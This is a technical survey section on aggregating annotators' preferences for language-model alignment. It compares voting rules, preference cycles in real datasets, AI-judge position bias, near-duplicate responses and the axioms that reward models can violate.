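The simplest remedy is to keep the grades that many interfaces already collect, but annotators can exaggerate them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when training responds to the strength of reported preferences, an annotator always gains by overstating theirs, and gains more the more they overstate. If everyone does so, all the reports become extreme and combining them amounts to counting votes.

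### Keeping track of who gave which answer

A developer who recorded which annotator gave each answer, and had many comparisons from each, could fit a separate reward function to each annotator and average the results. Gölz and colleagues point out that with enough answers this would recover each person's benefits, apart from a constant, and reduce distortion to 1, which means no loss.

Standard training pools everyone's answers, which gives a different result because the curve makes the average of people's choices differ from an average person's choice. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) expresses the difference as a variance term that depends on how widely preferences are spread. In the example with X and Y, the pooled reward model scores the two equally, while averaging over individuals puts X ahead by 0.057.

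Wojtowicz and colleagues develop this approach furthest. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that a person's benefit is a weighted sum of them. They then summarise a model by its "impact", which records how much of each feature the model's choices deliver compared with flipping a coin:

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big].$$

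Here $z$ is a choice between two options that the model will face in use, $\alpha_z$ is the difference between their features, and $\theta$ holds the model's own weights on the features. A person with weights $\theta_n$ gets a benefit of $\theta_n\cdot\psi$. For example, someone who puts a weight of 2 on accuracy and −1 on length gets $2\times 0.3 - 1\times 0.1 = 0.5$ from a model with an impact of 0.3 on accuracy and 0.1 on length.

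Their main theorem is that the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and that each point inside it corresponds to exactly one model, ignoring differences that never affect a choice. A developer can therefore choose the impacts first and then find the model that produces them. Maximising total benefit becomes a standard linear programming problem, which computers can solve easily.

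The developer can also add conditions, such as a minimum benefit, or floor, for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best model under such floors maximises a weighted total of benefits, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. Setting a floor turns the vague aim of protecting minorities into a number that people can debate.

The researchers tested the framework on human choices in four areas. In the first, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose which organisations should receive donated food. In the third, people chose whom a vehicle should spare in trolley problems from the Moral Machine website. In the fourth, they chose between language-model responses from Community Alignment. The researchers fitted separate weights to each person and compared the best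 achievable total with random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person.

| Data | Comparisons per person | Accuracy on held-out choices | Average majority margin | Benefit lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 57 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 45 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

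The margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice, so a margin of 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83 to 17. Random dictatorship lost more when people agreed less. Random dictatorship ignores strength of preference, but it also picks the minority's choice some of the time even when nobody feels strongly, so its losses are probably larger than ignoring strength alone would cause.

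On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features should count in an option's favour but differed over how much. On trolley problems and language-model responses, many wanted opposite things. For the language-model data, even the model with the highest total benefit left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than a coin flip would have. Floors removed this harm but lowered the average, mostly because of a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet.

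The approach needs many comparisons from each person. With 480 comparisons each, the fitted weights predicted new choices well, and some error was unavoidable because people contradicted themselves on about 7 percent of repeated questions. With 69 comparisons each on trolley problems, the predictions were only modestly better than guessing. InstructGPT's contractors labelled far more than that, but a volunteer or an ordinary user may never label that many.

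For language-model responses, the researchers also had to compress each text into 15 features, and they don't claim that 15 is enough. The assumption that benefits are weighted sums matters less. When they allowed curved relationships, a model chosen under the weighted-sum assumption lost at most 4 percent of the achievable benefit.

### Training more than one model

All of these remedies still end with one model that treats everyone alike. Another group of proposals drops that goal.

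In 2025, Halpern and several colleagues proposed a reward ensemble, a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's split on each pair of responses. The 11-annotator example needs three models. One ranks the responses ABC and has a weight of 5/11, while the other two rank them BCA and CAB and have weights of 3/11 each. This ensemble reproduces the 8–3, 8–3 and 6–5 votes exactly, which no single reward model can do because the majorities form a cycle.

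A developer can use an ensemble of reward models to show the user several answers, write one answer that reflects all the views, choose the model closest to a user's stated preferences, or pick a model at random for each answer. Picking at random works much like random dictatorship and has the same drawbacks for medical advice.

An ensemble can match people's pairwise votes without matching their rankings, since different sets of rankings can produce the same votes. It could make B look like everyone's second choice when A really is, and the developer would then offer the wrong compromise.

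Other methods group annotators by demographics or by their answers and train a reward model for each group. This can work better than any single model. Suppose half the users get a benefit of 1 from one response and nothing from another, and the other half the reverse. Any model that treats all users alike gives an average benefit of 0.5, while matching the model to each user's type gives 1.

Groups usually overlap, since a user may be a nurse, a parent and a Spanish speaker at once. Ten groups can form 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate model for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method for training one model that takes a user's groups into account. As the data grow, its distortion within every group approaches the $D(\kappa)$ that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population. If a group's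 members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the distortion approaches 1. If group membership doesn't help predict what people want, the method can't improve on the general limit.

A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. Training used one simulated comparison per person, and held-out ratings measured the benefit. Average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The test is useful because it measures benefit directly instead of relying on votes, but choosing between four coffees is much simpler than choosing between open-ended texts.

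Personalisation goes further and adapts the model to each user. No user supplies enough comparisons to train a separate model, so these methods describe each user with a few numbers in a shared model and estimate those numbers from a handful of the user's choices. Many annotator disagreements, such as those over length and formatting, seem well suited to this, because users who like short answers and users who like long ones can each get what they prefer without a vote.

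Even with personalised models, some choices must still be made collectively. A new user has no history, so the developer still needs a default. Some answers also affect people other than the user. For example, a user who asks for instructions for making a weapon can't be the one to decide whether the model should provide them. In kidney allocation, several patients need the same organ, and training a separate model for each person would only reproduce the disagreement over who should receive it.

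Even where personalisation works, someone has to decide how far it should go. Halpern and colleagues mention the concern that it narrows the information people see and reinforces what they already believe, which has led to calls for limits. On the medicine question, a developer could give the direct answer to the seven annotators who rank it first. But a shared rule has to settle whether a model should tell people what they want to hear about stopping a prescribed drug, and the annotators may disagree about that too.

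## How often real preference data contain cycles, and how often the rule changes the winner

The 19-annotator and 11-annotator examples show how voting rules can disagree, but not how often they do. If real majorities seldom cycle, and plurality, Borda and Condorcet methods usually select the same response, a developer who picks the wrong rule loses little. How often majorities cycle and how often the rule changes the winner are separate questions. On the medicine question, the rules disagree without any cycle. The eleven annotators' majorities do form a cycle, but plurality, Borda and ranked pairs all select A.

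Only cycles in people's rankings of responses are direct evidence about annotators. Cycles can also appear in rankings of whole models, based on people's judgments or game results, and in the judgments of AI models.

### Designers ranking the same images

Measuring cycles requires several people to rank every response to the same prompt. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected such rankings for images. Four text-to-image models each produced a design from the same brief, such as one for a poster or a logo. Five professional designers compared all six pairs without knowing which model had made which image, and software turned each designer's choices into a ranking.

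Five designers judged style, and five others mostly judged whether the image followed the brief. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. If the five designers judging each prompt had ranked the images at random, 21.1 percent of prompts would have contained at least one majority cycle.

| Group | Criterion | Pairs on which two designers agree | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Overall preference | 58% | 15.0% |
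| Style | Mood and tone | 57% | 12.5% |
| Style | Visual hierarchy | 56% | 8.7% |
| Style | Colour harmony | 55% | 13.8% |
| Style | Typography (craft) | 56% | 7.5% |
| Brief | Overall preference | 58% | 15.0% |
| Brief | Colour accuracy | 57% | 11.3% |
| Brief | Spatial accuracy | 59% | 15.0% |
| Brief | Typography (correct text) | 61% | 6.2% |

All nine rates are below the random rate, but only four are significantly below it, because 80 prompts is a small sample. The pooled result is much clearer, with cycles on 84 of the 720 prompts (about 12 percent), compared with about 152 expected from random rankings. The differences between criteria are no larger than chance would produce if all nine had the same true rate, so the table doesn't show that some criteria cause more cycles than others.

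The designers still disagreed often. They split 3–2 on 47 percent of pairs, compared with 62.5 percent for random voting, and the average majority contained 74 percent of the designers. Zhu and colleagues give 62.5 percent as the chance level for that average, but this is the probability of a 3–2 split. The average majority among five random voters is about 69 percent, so the designers' majorities were only slightly larger than chance.

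With random rankings, about a third of the prompts with a cycle still have a Condorcet winner, because the cycle involves only the other three images. If the same proportion holds for the designers' rankings, about 8 percent of their prompts had no Condorcet winner.

### Whether noise explains the designers' cycles

Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on three other datasets, each time drawing four options and five people at random. People ranked types of sushi in the first dataset, rated films in the second (MovieLens), and ranked AI-generated images in the third (HPSv2). The researchers used only the four best image generators in HPSv2, because obviously bad images would have made agreement too easy.

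A simple model shows how many cycles noise alone would produce. Suppose each person holds one shared ranking with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise ranks at random. Let $\tau$ be the share of pairs of options on which two people agree minus the share on which they disagree. In this model $\tau$ averages $\lambda^2$, so the measured agreement determines $\lambda$.

If at least three of the five people hold the shared ranking, that ranking wins every contest and there is no cycle. If none or one of them holds it, the chance of a cycle is 21.1 percent, the same as for random rankings. If exactly two hold it, the chance is 16.7 percent. The overall probability is therefore

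$$0.211\big[(1-\lambda)^5 + 5\lambda(1-\lambda)^4\big] + 0.167\cdot 10\,\lambda^2(1-\lambda)^3.$$

| Data | Average $\tau$ | Cycles predicted from noise | Cycles observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designs, nine criteria | 0.15 | 13% | 12% |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 14% | 11% |
| Films | 0.22 | 10% | 15% |
| AI-generated images (HPSv2) | 0.30 | 7% | 6% |

Noise around a weak shared ranking is enough to explain every cycle in three of the four datasets, but not in the film dataset. People may have cyclic preferences about films. However, the films were originally rated from 1 to 5, so converting the ratings into strict rankings required breaking many ties, which could have affected the result.

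A panel of five cannot show that any particular cycle is real. The majorities in a three-option cycle average at most two thirds of the vote, so at least two of the three must be 3–2. If one designer in either of these majorities had voted the other way, the cycle would have disappeared.

If the cycles reflected stable preferences, a model that can represent them should predict the designers' choices better than one that gives each image a single score. Zhu and colleagues trained both kinds. The model that took both images as input correctly predicted 61.1 percent of held-out choices, compared with 58.3 percent for the best single-score model. This is weak evidence that designers' preferences cycle, because the advantage almost vanished when the researchers also gave the model the criterion that applied, and because a model with both images as input can use many kinds of information besides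 cycles.

None of the 3,600 sets of six choices made by individual designers contained a cycle, so the cycles in this dataset come from combining different designers' rankings. The designers' consistency is surprising given how little they agreed with one another, but the comparison tool may have prevented contradictions by letting them continue until their ranking was "settled".

### Why few cycles do not rule out factions

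Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers had a weak shared order of preference with individual noise, which fits the data. They also conclude that the low cycle rates rule out rival factions with consistent but different tastes, but that doesn't follow.

If the five designers belong to two factions, one faction has at least three members, so its ranking wins every contest and no cycle can occur. If three factions split 2–2–1 and their rankings are unrelated, 17 percent of prompts have a cycle, still fewer than with five independent random rankings. Factions raise the rate above the random level only if their rankings form something like the circular pattern in the 11-annotator example.

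The agreement figures are better evidence against factions. If three designers had one ranking and two had the reverse, two randomly chosen designers would agree on 40 percent of pairs on average. The designers averaged 58 percent, so this kind of split cannot have been common. But factions that share some preferences could produce the same figure.

Zhu and colleagues recommend training one model on everybody's votes because they think there are no factions for a more complex model to find. Yet in each group one designer repeatedly disagreed with the others. In the style group, the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria. That designer may have been careless, or may have had a different taste that lost nearly every vote, and a developer can't tell which from the number of cycles.

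### Sports results, music charts and city statistics

Most of the designers' cycles are probably noise, but they come from lists of only four options. Boehmer and Schaar (2023) examined longer lists in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*. They collected 7,582 "elections" in a loose sense. The candidates include racing drivers, songs, universities and cities, and a vote may be the result of one Formula 1 race, one day's Spotify chart or one measure of a city's quality of life. Few of the votes record people's stated preferences. For their analysis, they took 500 samples from each of twelve sources, with 15 candidates and 30 votes in every sample.

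A Condorcet winner existed in 86 percent of these elections. Some contests were tied because the number of votes was even, and in another 8 percent of elections a candidate tied at least one contest but lost none. In the remaining 6 percent, every candidate lost at least one contest.

When there was a Condorcet winner, plurality and Borda each selected it 88 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for instant runoff. Boehmer and Schaar were slightly surprised that Borda did no better than plurality, since it uses much more of each ranking. Although their rates were equal, the two rules often missed the Condorcet winner in different elections. They selected the same winner in 74 percent of all elections, so switching from one to the other would change the result in about a quarter of them.

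The averages depend heavily on the source. Weekly tennis rankings change little, so almost all the votes in a season are similar. In sources like this, about 96 percent of elections had a Condorcet winner, and every rule selected it at least 95 percent of the time. At the other extreme, each vote in the city data ranks cities by a different measure. Only 37 percent of those elections had a Condorcet winner, and plurality selected it 46 percent of the time. Votes from annotators who care about different qualities, such as accuracy, brevity and tone, may be more like the city data than the tennis rankings.

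When there was no Condorcet winner, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair of rules except instant runoff and a closely related two-round method. Borda and Copeland still often selected the same candidate, as did the rules based on first choices.

By contrast, most earlier studies used three to five candidates and found that a Condorcet winner nearly always existed, according to Boehmer and Schaar. In one of those studies, 6.7 percent of elections in one dataset had no Condorcet winner, compared with fewer than 0.3 percent in each of the others. The elections in the earlier studies also tended to have many more voters. A developer with few annotators and many responses is therefore likely to see less agreement between rules.

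### People and games ranking whole models

Developers also use voting to compare entire models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applied Condorcet methods to 33,000 of the site's conversations, covering 20 models that are now obsolete. The paper reports some cycles and describes one in detail.

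The cycle involves three low-ranked models. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat chatglm-6b by 20 votes, chatglm-6b beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy by two, and gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by two. A two-vote margin is within one standard error of a tie in any contest with at least four votes, so this cycle could easily be noise. The maximal lottery gives gpt4all-13b-snoozy 83 percent of the probability because the margin between the other two models is the largest. Without its two-vote loss to chatglm-6b, gpt4all-13b-snoozy would have been the Condorcet winner among the nine models left at that stage of the ranking.

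Lanctot and colleagues also treated tasks as voters. In one test, the voters were 54 Atari games, and each game's ballot listed eight game-playing programs in order of score. No two ballots were the same, but all nine voting methods selected the same program, Rainbow. Voters can therefore disagree considerably without the choice of rule changing the winner, if one candidate ranks high on nearly every ballot.

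Adding human players and a program that moved at random changed the plurality winner. Humans scored highest in 19 of the 54 games and Rainbow in 11, so plurality put humans first. But Rainbow beat every other contestant in a majority of games and also had the highest Borda score. Humans came sixth under Borda and seventh under Copeland. Most of the programs were variants of one design and split the first places between them, while humans had no similar rival. Near-duplicate responses cause the same problem under plurality.

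The rules diverged further in a test with 150 programs as candidates and only 46 tasks as voters. When each program had 13 attempts at a task, Borda selected program 12, while plurality, Copeland and ranked pairs selected program 119, which came seventh under Borda. Approval voting, which counted how often a program finished in the top ten, selected program 20.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a more recent comparison, *Game Arena*, in which language models play one another at chess, poker and the deception game Werewolf. At poker they found a clear Condorcet winner, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which won between 57 and 76 percent of its matches against each of nine opponents. It also won the most money on average, so every reasonable rule would put it first.

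The counting method affects the ranking below first place. Grok 4, from xAI, won the third-most money, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. One of them was GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90 percent of their matches. Large victories raise a model's average winnings, but under a Copeland score Grok 4 would have just three wins. Developers face the same choice when they decide whether to measure how strongly annotators prefer a response or only count how many do.

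The rules also give different results if we treat the three games (chess, Werewolf and poker) as three voters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and Werewolf, so it wins under plurality and is the Condorcet winner. Gemini 3 Flash came second in both but finished two places above Gemini 3 Pro at poker, so the two have equal Borda scores if every game ranks the same models.

These results show how voting rules behave on real data, but they provide little evidence about cycles among annotators. A chess or poker result records which model won, and a model can win because its style works well against that opponent. A vote in Chatbot Arena expresses a person's preference, but different visitors judge different pairs on different prompts. A cycle among models could therefore arise even if majority preferences contained no cycle on any single prompt.

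### AI judges that depend on the order

Many developers use AI judges in place of some annotators. These judges can produce cycles even when no values conflict, because their verdicts may depend on which response comes first.

Zhu and colleagues had six open models judge the designers' image pairs in both orders. The judges chose the same position both times, and therefore different images, on 44 to 87 percent of pairs. Suppose a judge chooses by position on a share $q$ of pairs and follows a consistent ranking on the rest. If a developer shows each pair once in random order, each verdict contradicts the judge's ranking with probability $e = q/2$.

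For three responses, a cycle appears if only the verdict between the best and the worst is reversed, or if only the other two verdicts are. If the errors are independent, the probability is

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

This gives a cycle in 17 percent of sets of three for the least biased of the six judges and 25 percent for the most biased, the same rate as flipping coins. Collecting more verdicts in random order would reveal the bias, but each new set with one verdict per pair would contain just as many cycles.

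Showing responses in a fixed order can hide an AI judge's position bias. If the developer presents every pair in the order of one list, a judge that always picks the first response will rank the responses in list order. Its choices will contain no cycles, even though it ignores the content. A low cycle rate is therefore not enough to show that an AI judge is reliable.

Even when Zhu and colleagues counted contradictory verdicts as ties, the judges agreed with the designers' majority on only 51 to 54 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL were less affected by order, with the rate of contradictory verdicts falling from 78 to 46 percent, but their agreement with the designers hardly changed. Developers therefore still need human judgments to find out whether people's preferences cycle. All six judges were fairly small and were judging images, so stronger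 models may do better on text.

### Testing four rules on simulated juries

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, tested how often the voting rule changes the selected response. In her method, each reward model in a jury is fitted to one annotator and ranks several candidate responses. A voting rule then selects the response the user sees. She used simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who differed in how much they valued care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

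She asked juries about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Some juries came from a single century, and others drew equally from all three centuries. For each question and type of jury, she drew 200 juries of 30 members, applied plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland, and recorded which response won most often under each rule.

All four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases with single-century juries, but in only one of three with mixed juries. These are the four cases where they differed, with the winning responses identified by number:

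| Jury | Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21st century | Marriage | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 21st century | Witchcraft | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed | Gender equality | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Mixed | Marriage | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Plurality and instant runoff agree in every row, and Borda and Copeland agree in three of the four. Boehmer and Schaar found a similar grouping in elections without a Condorcet winner. The choice between counting first choices and using the whole ranking may therefore matter more in practice than the older dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

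Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more when jurors come from diverse groups, but twelve cases are too few to establish this. If the four disagreements had fallen at random among them, the mixed juries would have had at least two about 24 percent of the time.

Her results also suggest that diversity alone doesn't explain when the rules disagree. The twentieth-century juries were almost as divided as the mixed ones, with an average correlation between two jurors' rankings of 0.08 or 0.09, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 in the mixed juries. Yet all four rules agreed on all three questions for the twentieth century. They disagreed on two questions for the twenty-first century, where jurors' rankings were much more alike, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.40. Whether the rules agree probably depends on how the jurors' disagreements are arranged, such as whether one group's first choice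 is another group's last.

The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn. Across 200 draws of mixed juries considering marriage, the most frequent winner under plurality won only 47 percent of the time, and the most frequent winner under instant runoff won 41 percent. A developer who drew a single jury of 30 would often have got a different response from another jury under the same rule.

Freedman chose the simulated annotators' values by hand, so the amount and kind of disagreement were assumed. She also says the experiment is too small to show in general when, or how much, the choice of rule matters. It does show that reasonable rules can select different answers to moral questions even when no one designed the rankings to produce that result.

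### A study that could settle the question

The human rankings above concern images, food and films. In a better test for language models, many annotators would fully rank the same responses to prompts, including medical, moral and political ones, where people disagree for different reasons. Meta's Community Alignment dataset has suitable shared prompts, but its annotators picked only their favourite response, and cycles cannot be detected from first choices alone.

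A study would need many more than five annotators to show that a cycle is real. In any cycle of three, at least one majority is two thirds or less. A two-thirds majority is two standard errors from a tie when there are 36 annotators, so even the clearest cycle needs at least that many. If the weakest majority is 55 percent, as in the 11-annotator example, the study needs about 400. On the medicine question, where the split is 10–9, it would need more than 1,400 to show that the wider population prefers the referral to the balanced answer.

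The researchers should also measure noise. They could divide the annotators into two random halves and check whether a cycle found in one half appears in the other. They could also ask some annotators to rank the same responses again a few weeks later, to see how often individuals change their minds. If the cycle appears in both halves and annotators mostly repeat their rankings, it is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part or to hasty answers.

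The same rankings would show how often plurality, Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs select different responses. Researchers should also estimate how often each winner would change with another panel of the same size. If changing the panel changes the winner more often than changing the rule does, the developer should hire more annotators before debating the rule.

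## What training does to the chosen rule

Theorems about voting rules usually assume a fixed list of responses, each with its own score. In training, a language model generates the responses, a neural network with shared parameters scores them, and an optimiser then pushes the language model towards the highest-scoring ones. Each of these steps can change the result even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

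### How the sampled responses decide the winner

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it depends on which opponents turn up. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same model, and counts two identical responses as a tie. On the medicine question, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the shares of the direct answer (A), the balanced answer (B) and the referral (C) among the sampled responses. Then

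$$\text{Borda}(B) = \tfrac{12}{19}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b + \tfrac{9}{19}c, \qquad \text{Borda}(C) = \tfrac{10}{19}a + \tfrac{10}{19}b + \tfrac{1}{2}c.$$

Subtracting one from the other, and using $a + b + c = 1$, gives

$$\text{Borda}(B) - \text{Borda}(C) = \frac{4a - b - c}{38} = \frac{5a-1}{38}.$$

B therefore beats C only if A, the direct answer, makes up more than one fifth of the sampled responses, the same threshold as in self-play. If the model gives the direct answer only 10 percent of the time, C wins. A can never win, since B and C do at least as well as A against every opponent, but its share of the samples determines which of the other two wins.

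If the developer trains on majority labels with only a weak penalty on large scores, C, the Condorcet winner, comes first whatever the sampling shares are, because it wins every contest. In a cycle, the shares can determine which response comes first. Majority labels lead to a three-way tie in the 11-annotator example, but sampling B more often than the others breaks the tie in A's favor, because A beats B.

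### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates split first choices under plurality. Under Borda they change the mix of opponents, which can help or hurt responses that nobody copied.

Suppose the developer compares every pair on a list equally often, and annotators split evenly between different versions of the same answer. If the list contains one direct answer, one referral and four versions of the balanced answer, the direct answer's share is one sixth, which is below one fifth, so the referral wins. The balanced answer loses because its extra versions reduce the share of the direct answer, the opponent it beats most easily.

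Halpern and colleagues say that if a new response is close enough to an existing one, a reward model should give the two almost the same score, and all the other scores should barely change. In 2025, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that standard Bradley–Terry training doesn't meet this requirement. In the medicine question, for example, B scores 0.07 higher than C when there is one copy of each answer. Adding a second direct answer raises that gap to 0.16, and the increase doesn't shrink as the copy gets closer to the original.

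A developer can delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose weighting responses by how unusual they are. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response on the list. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two weights:

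$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

If the three medical answers each occupy a third of the space and the developer adds a second direct answer, the two direct answers split one third between them. Their combined weight and the gap between B and C stay the same. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method passes the test as long as annotators' preferences change gradually across the space.

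The method stops accidental copies from choosing the winner, but the result then depends partly on how the developer measures similarity. An embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text) might put "you can stop taking it" very close to "you can't stop taking it", and the two would have to share a weight although they give opposite advice. The weights also don't depend on how often people would see or want a response, so a strange answer in an empty part of the space can get a large weight. On the medicine question, the one-fifth threshold still applies, but to the direct answer's share of the space.

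### Votes between close relatives

The theory of near-duplicates assumes that annotators are close to evenly split between similar responses. Evidence on similar models complicates this. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena. They tested whether Bradley–Terry scores predict votes between related models as well as they predict votes between unrelated ones. To do so they added a multiplier $k$ to the usual formula:

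$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(k\,(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

They set $k$ to 1 for unrelated models. Excluding ties, they estimated $k$ at 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other pairs from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3 percent implied by the two models' results against shared opponents.

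Related models also tied more often, in 43 or 44 percent of votes between versions or sizes of the same model, compared with 35 percent for unrelated models. People may compare nearly identical answers only on the few details that differ, so they either see no important difference or agree fairly well on which is better. A choice between two very different answers depends more on taste.

The effect for versions depends on how ties are handled, and falls to about 1.2 when they are kept in the data. Estimates from a smaller, newer set of votes are in the same direction but less certain. The leaderboard hardly changes when Bakshi and colleagues correct for the effect, because about 89 percent of votes are between unrelated models.

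It is unclear whether the same thing happens in reward models, which score one response to one prompt, whereas Arena scores whole models across many prompts. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but their own check gave mixed results. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, pairs from the same model gave a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone. If the hypothesis is right, a developer who samples both responses from one model will get larger score gaps than one who compares different models. Multiplying every gap by 1.37 has the same effect on the final stage of training as cutting $\beta$ by 27 percent.

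Bakshi and colleagues also tested vote splitting by having four AI judges choose the best of three answers. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of the first raised the log-odds of the second answer over the first by 0.10. The shift would have been 0.69 if the near-copy had taken half of the first answer's votes and none of the second's. The average shift within individual prompts was only 0.03, which could be chance. Near-copies from different models therefore seem to split votes much less than exact copies would, at least with these judges.

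### Duplicates under Condorcet methods and lotteries

Adding a near-copy of C to the 11-annotator example changed the Copeland result, but not the ranked pairs winner or the maximal lottery. If the copy is exact, the two versions share C's 5/11 probability in the lottery.

Approximate copies are more troublesome. Halpern and colleagues point out that such copies can change a maximal lottery no matter how close they are to the original. The change is often harmless. For example, if a slightly better version of C appears, the lottery can move all of C's probability to it, and users will hardly notice.

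Narrow majorities make the problem more serious. On the medicine question, suppose the developer adds a second referral, C′. Eighteen of the nineteen annotators rank it next to C, but one who ranked C just above B puts C′ just below B. Ten annotators prefer C′ to C because of its wording. Now C beats B, B beats C′ and C′ beats C, each by 10–9, so there is a cycle instead of a Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery gives each of the three a third of the probability, so the balanced answer, B, which never appeared before, now appears a third of the time. Copeland produces a three-way tie, and ranked pairs needs an arbitrary tie-break because the three majorities are equal. A larger panel with a clearer majority for C would prevent this, since a close copy of C would then beat B as well.

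### When a reward model overrules everyone

So far each response has had its own score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the simplest case, in which the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is the list of features and $\theta$ is the list of weights that training adjusts. This setup resembles a reward model built by freezing a language model and training only a new final layer.

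The paper proves that such a reward model can violate unanimity, even when every annotator gives a complete ranking. It can also violate majority consistency, which requires the fitted reward model to produce the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form a ranking that some choice of weights would produce.

In a small example, responses differ in two features, detail and warmth. Two thirds of the annotators value both equally and judge a response by the sum of the two. The other third ignore warmth and want as little detail as possible.

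| Response | Detail | Warmth | Rank for two thirds | Rank for one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 90 | 40 | 1st | 4th | 0.82 |
| F | 60 | 60 | 2nd | 3rd | 0.58 |
| G | 10 | 10 | 4th | 2nd | 0 |
| H | 8 | 13 | 3rd | 1st | −0.01 |

Everyone prefers H to G because H's extra warmth more than makes up for its missing detail. But the fitted weights are about 0.0094 for detail and 0.0023 for warmth, so H loses 0.019 for its missing detail and gains only 0.007 for its warmth, and the reward model ranks G first. The model also violates majority consistency, because equal weights on the two features would have reproduced the majority's order of E, F, H, G.

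This happens because some pairs are much farther apart on the plane than others. E and G are far apart, so a small change in the weights has a large effect on how well the model predicts that comparison. The annotators agree only about H and G, the pair that affects the fit least, because the two are so close that ordering them correctly barely reduces the loss.

Changing the loss function doesn't solve this, because the theorem covers every strictly convex loss, and every convex loss that never decreases as the error grows, apart from trivial cases. Training on majority labels restores majority consistency but not unanimity. No linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee unanimity. Sometimes no choice of weights can satisfy every majority, so the method must overrule at least one. Because a 51 percent majority and a unanimous one give the method the same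 input, it may overrule the unanimous one.

The paper's alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, keeps that information:

1. Rule out every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.
2. Among the rankings that some choice of weights can produce, find the responses that can come first, and choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
3. Fill second place in the same way, then third, until the ranking is complete.

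In the example, this gives E, F, H, G. The method satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It always puts a response first if more than half the annotators rank it first, and moving a winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

The developer needs to know only which response the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous, and can estimate both by sampling. But each attempt to place a response requires solving a separate optimisation problem, so a list of 10,000 responses could require solving about 50 million. The method would also have to replace the ordinary training loop. The paper presents its results as theory and doesn't claim that the method trains a better model.

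### More flexible models and better data

Unanimity can fail even when the reward model is more flexible than a weighted sum. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that this can happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. It can also happen with a neural network that has one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, if the network's parameters have suitable limits.

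The construction for polynomials again uses two groups, of two thirds and one third, who disagree about every pair of responses except one. It places the two responses in that pair very close together and arranges the others so that one simple formula, and no other polynomial of the permitted degree, gives all the others the best possible scores. That formula puts the pair both groups agree on in the wrong order. The construction uses 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The construction for a network ten units wide uses 1,683.

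A developer can avoid violating unanimity on any fixed list of responses by using a reward model flexible enough to give each response its own score. Standard training then follows Borda, which satisfies unanimity. However, the theorems show that no fixed amount of flexibility is enough for every possible list.

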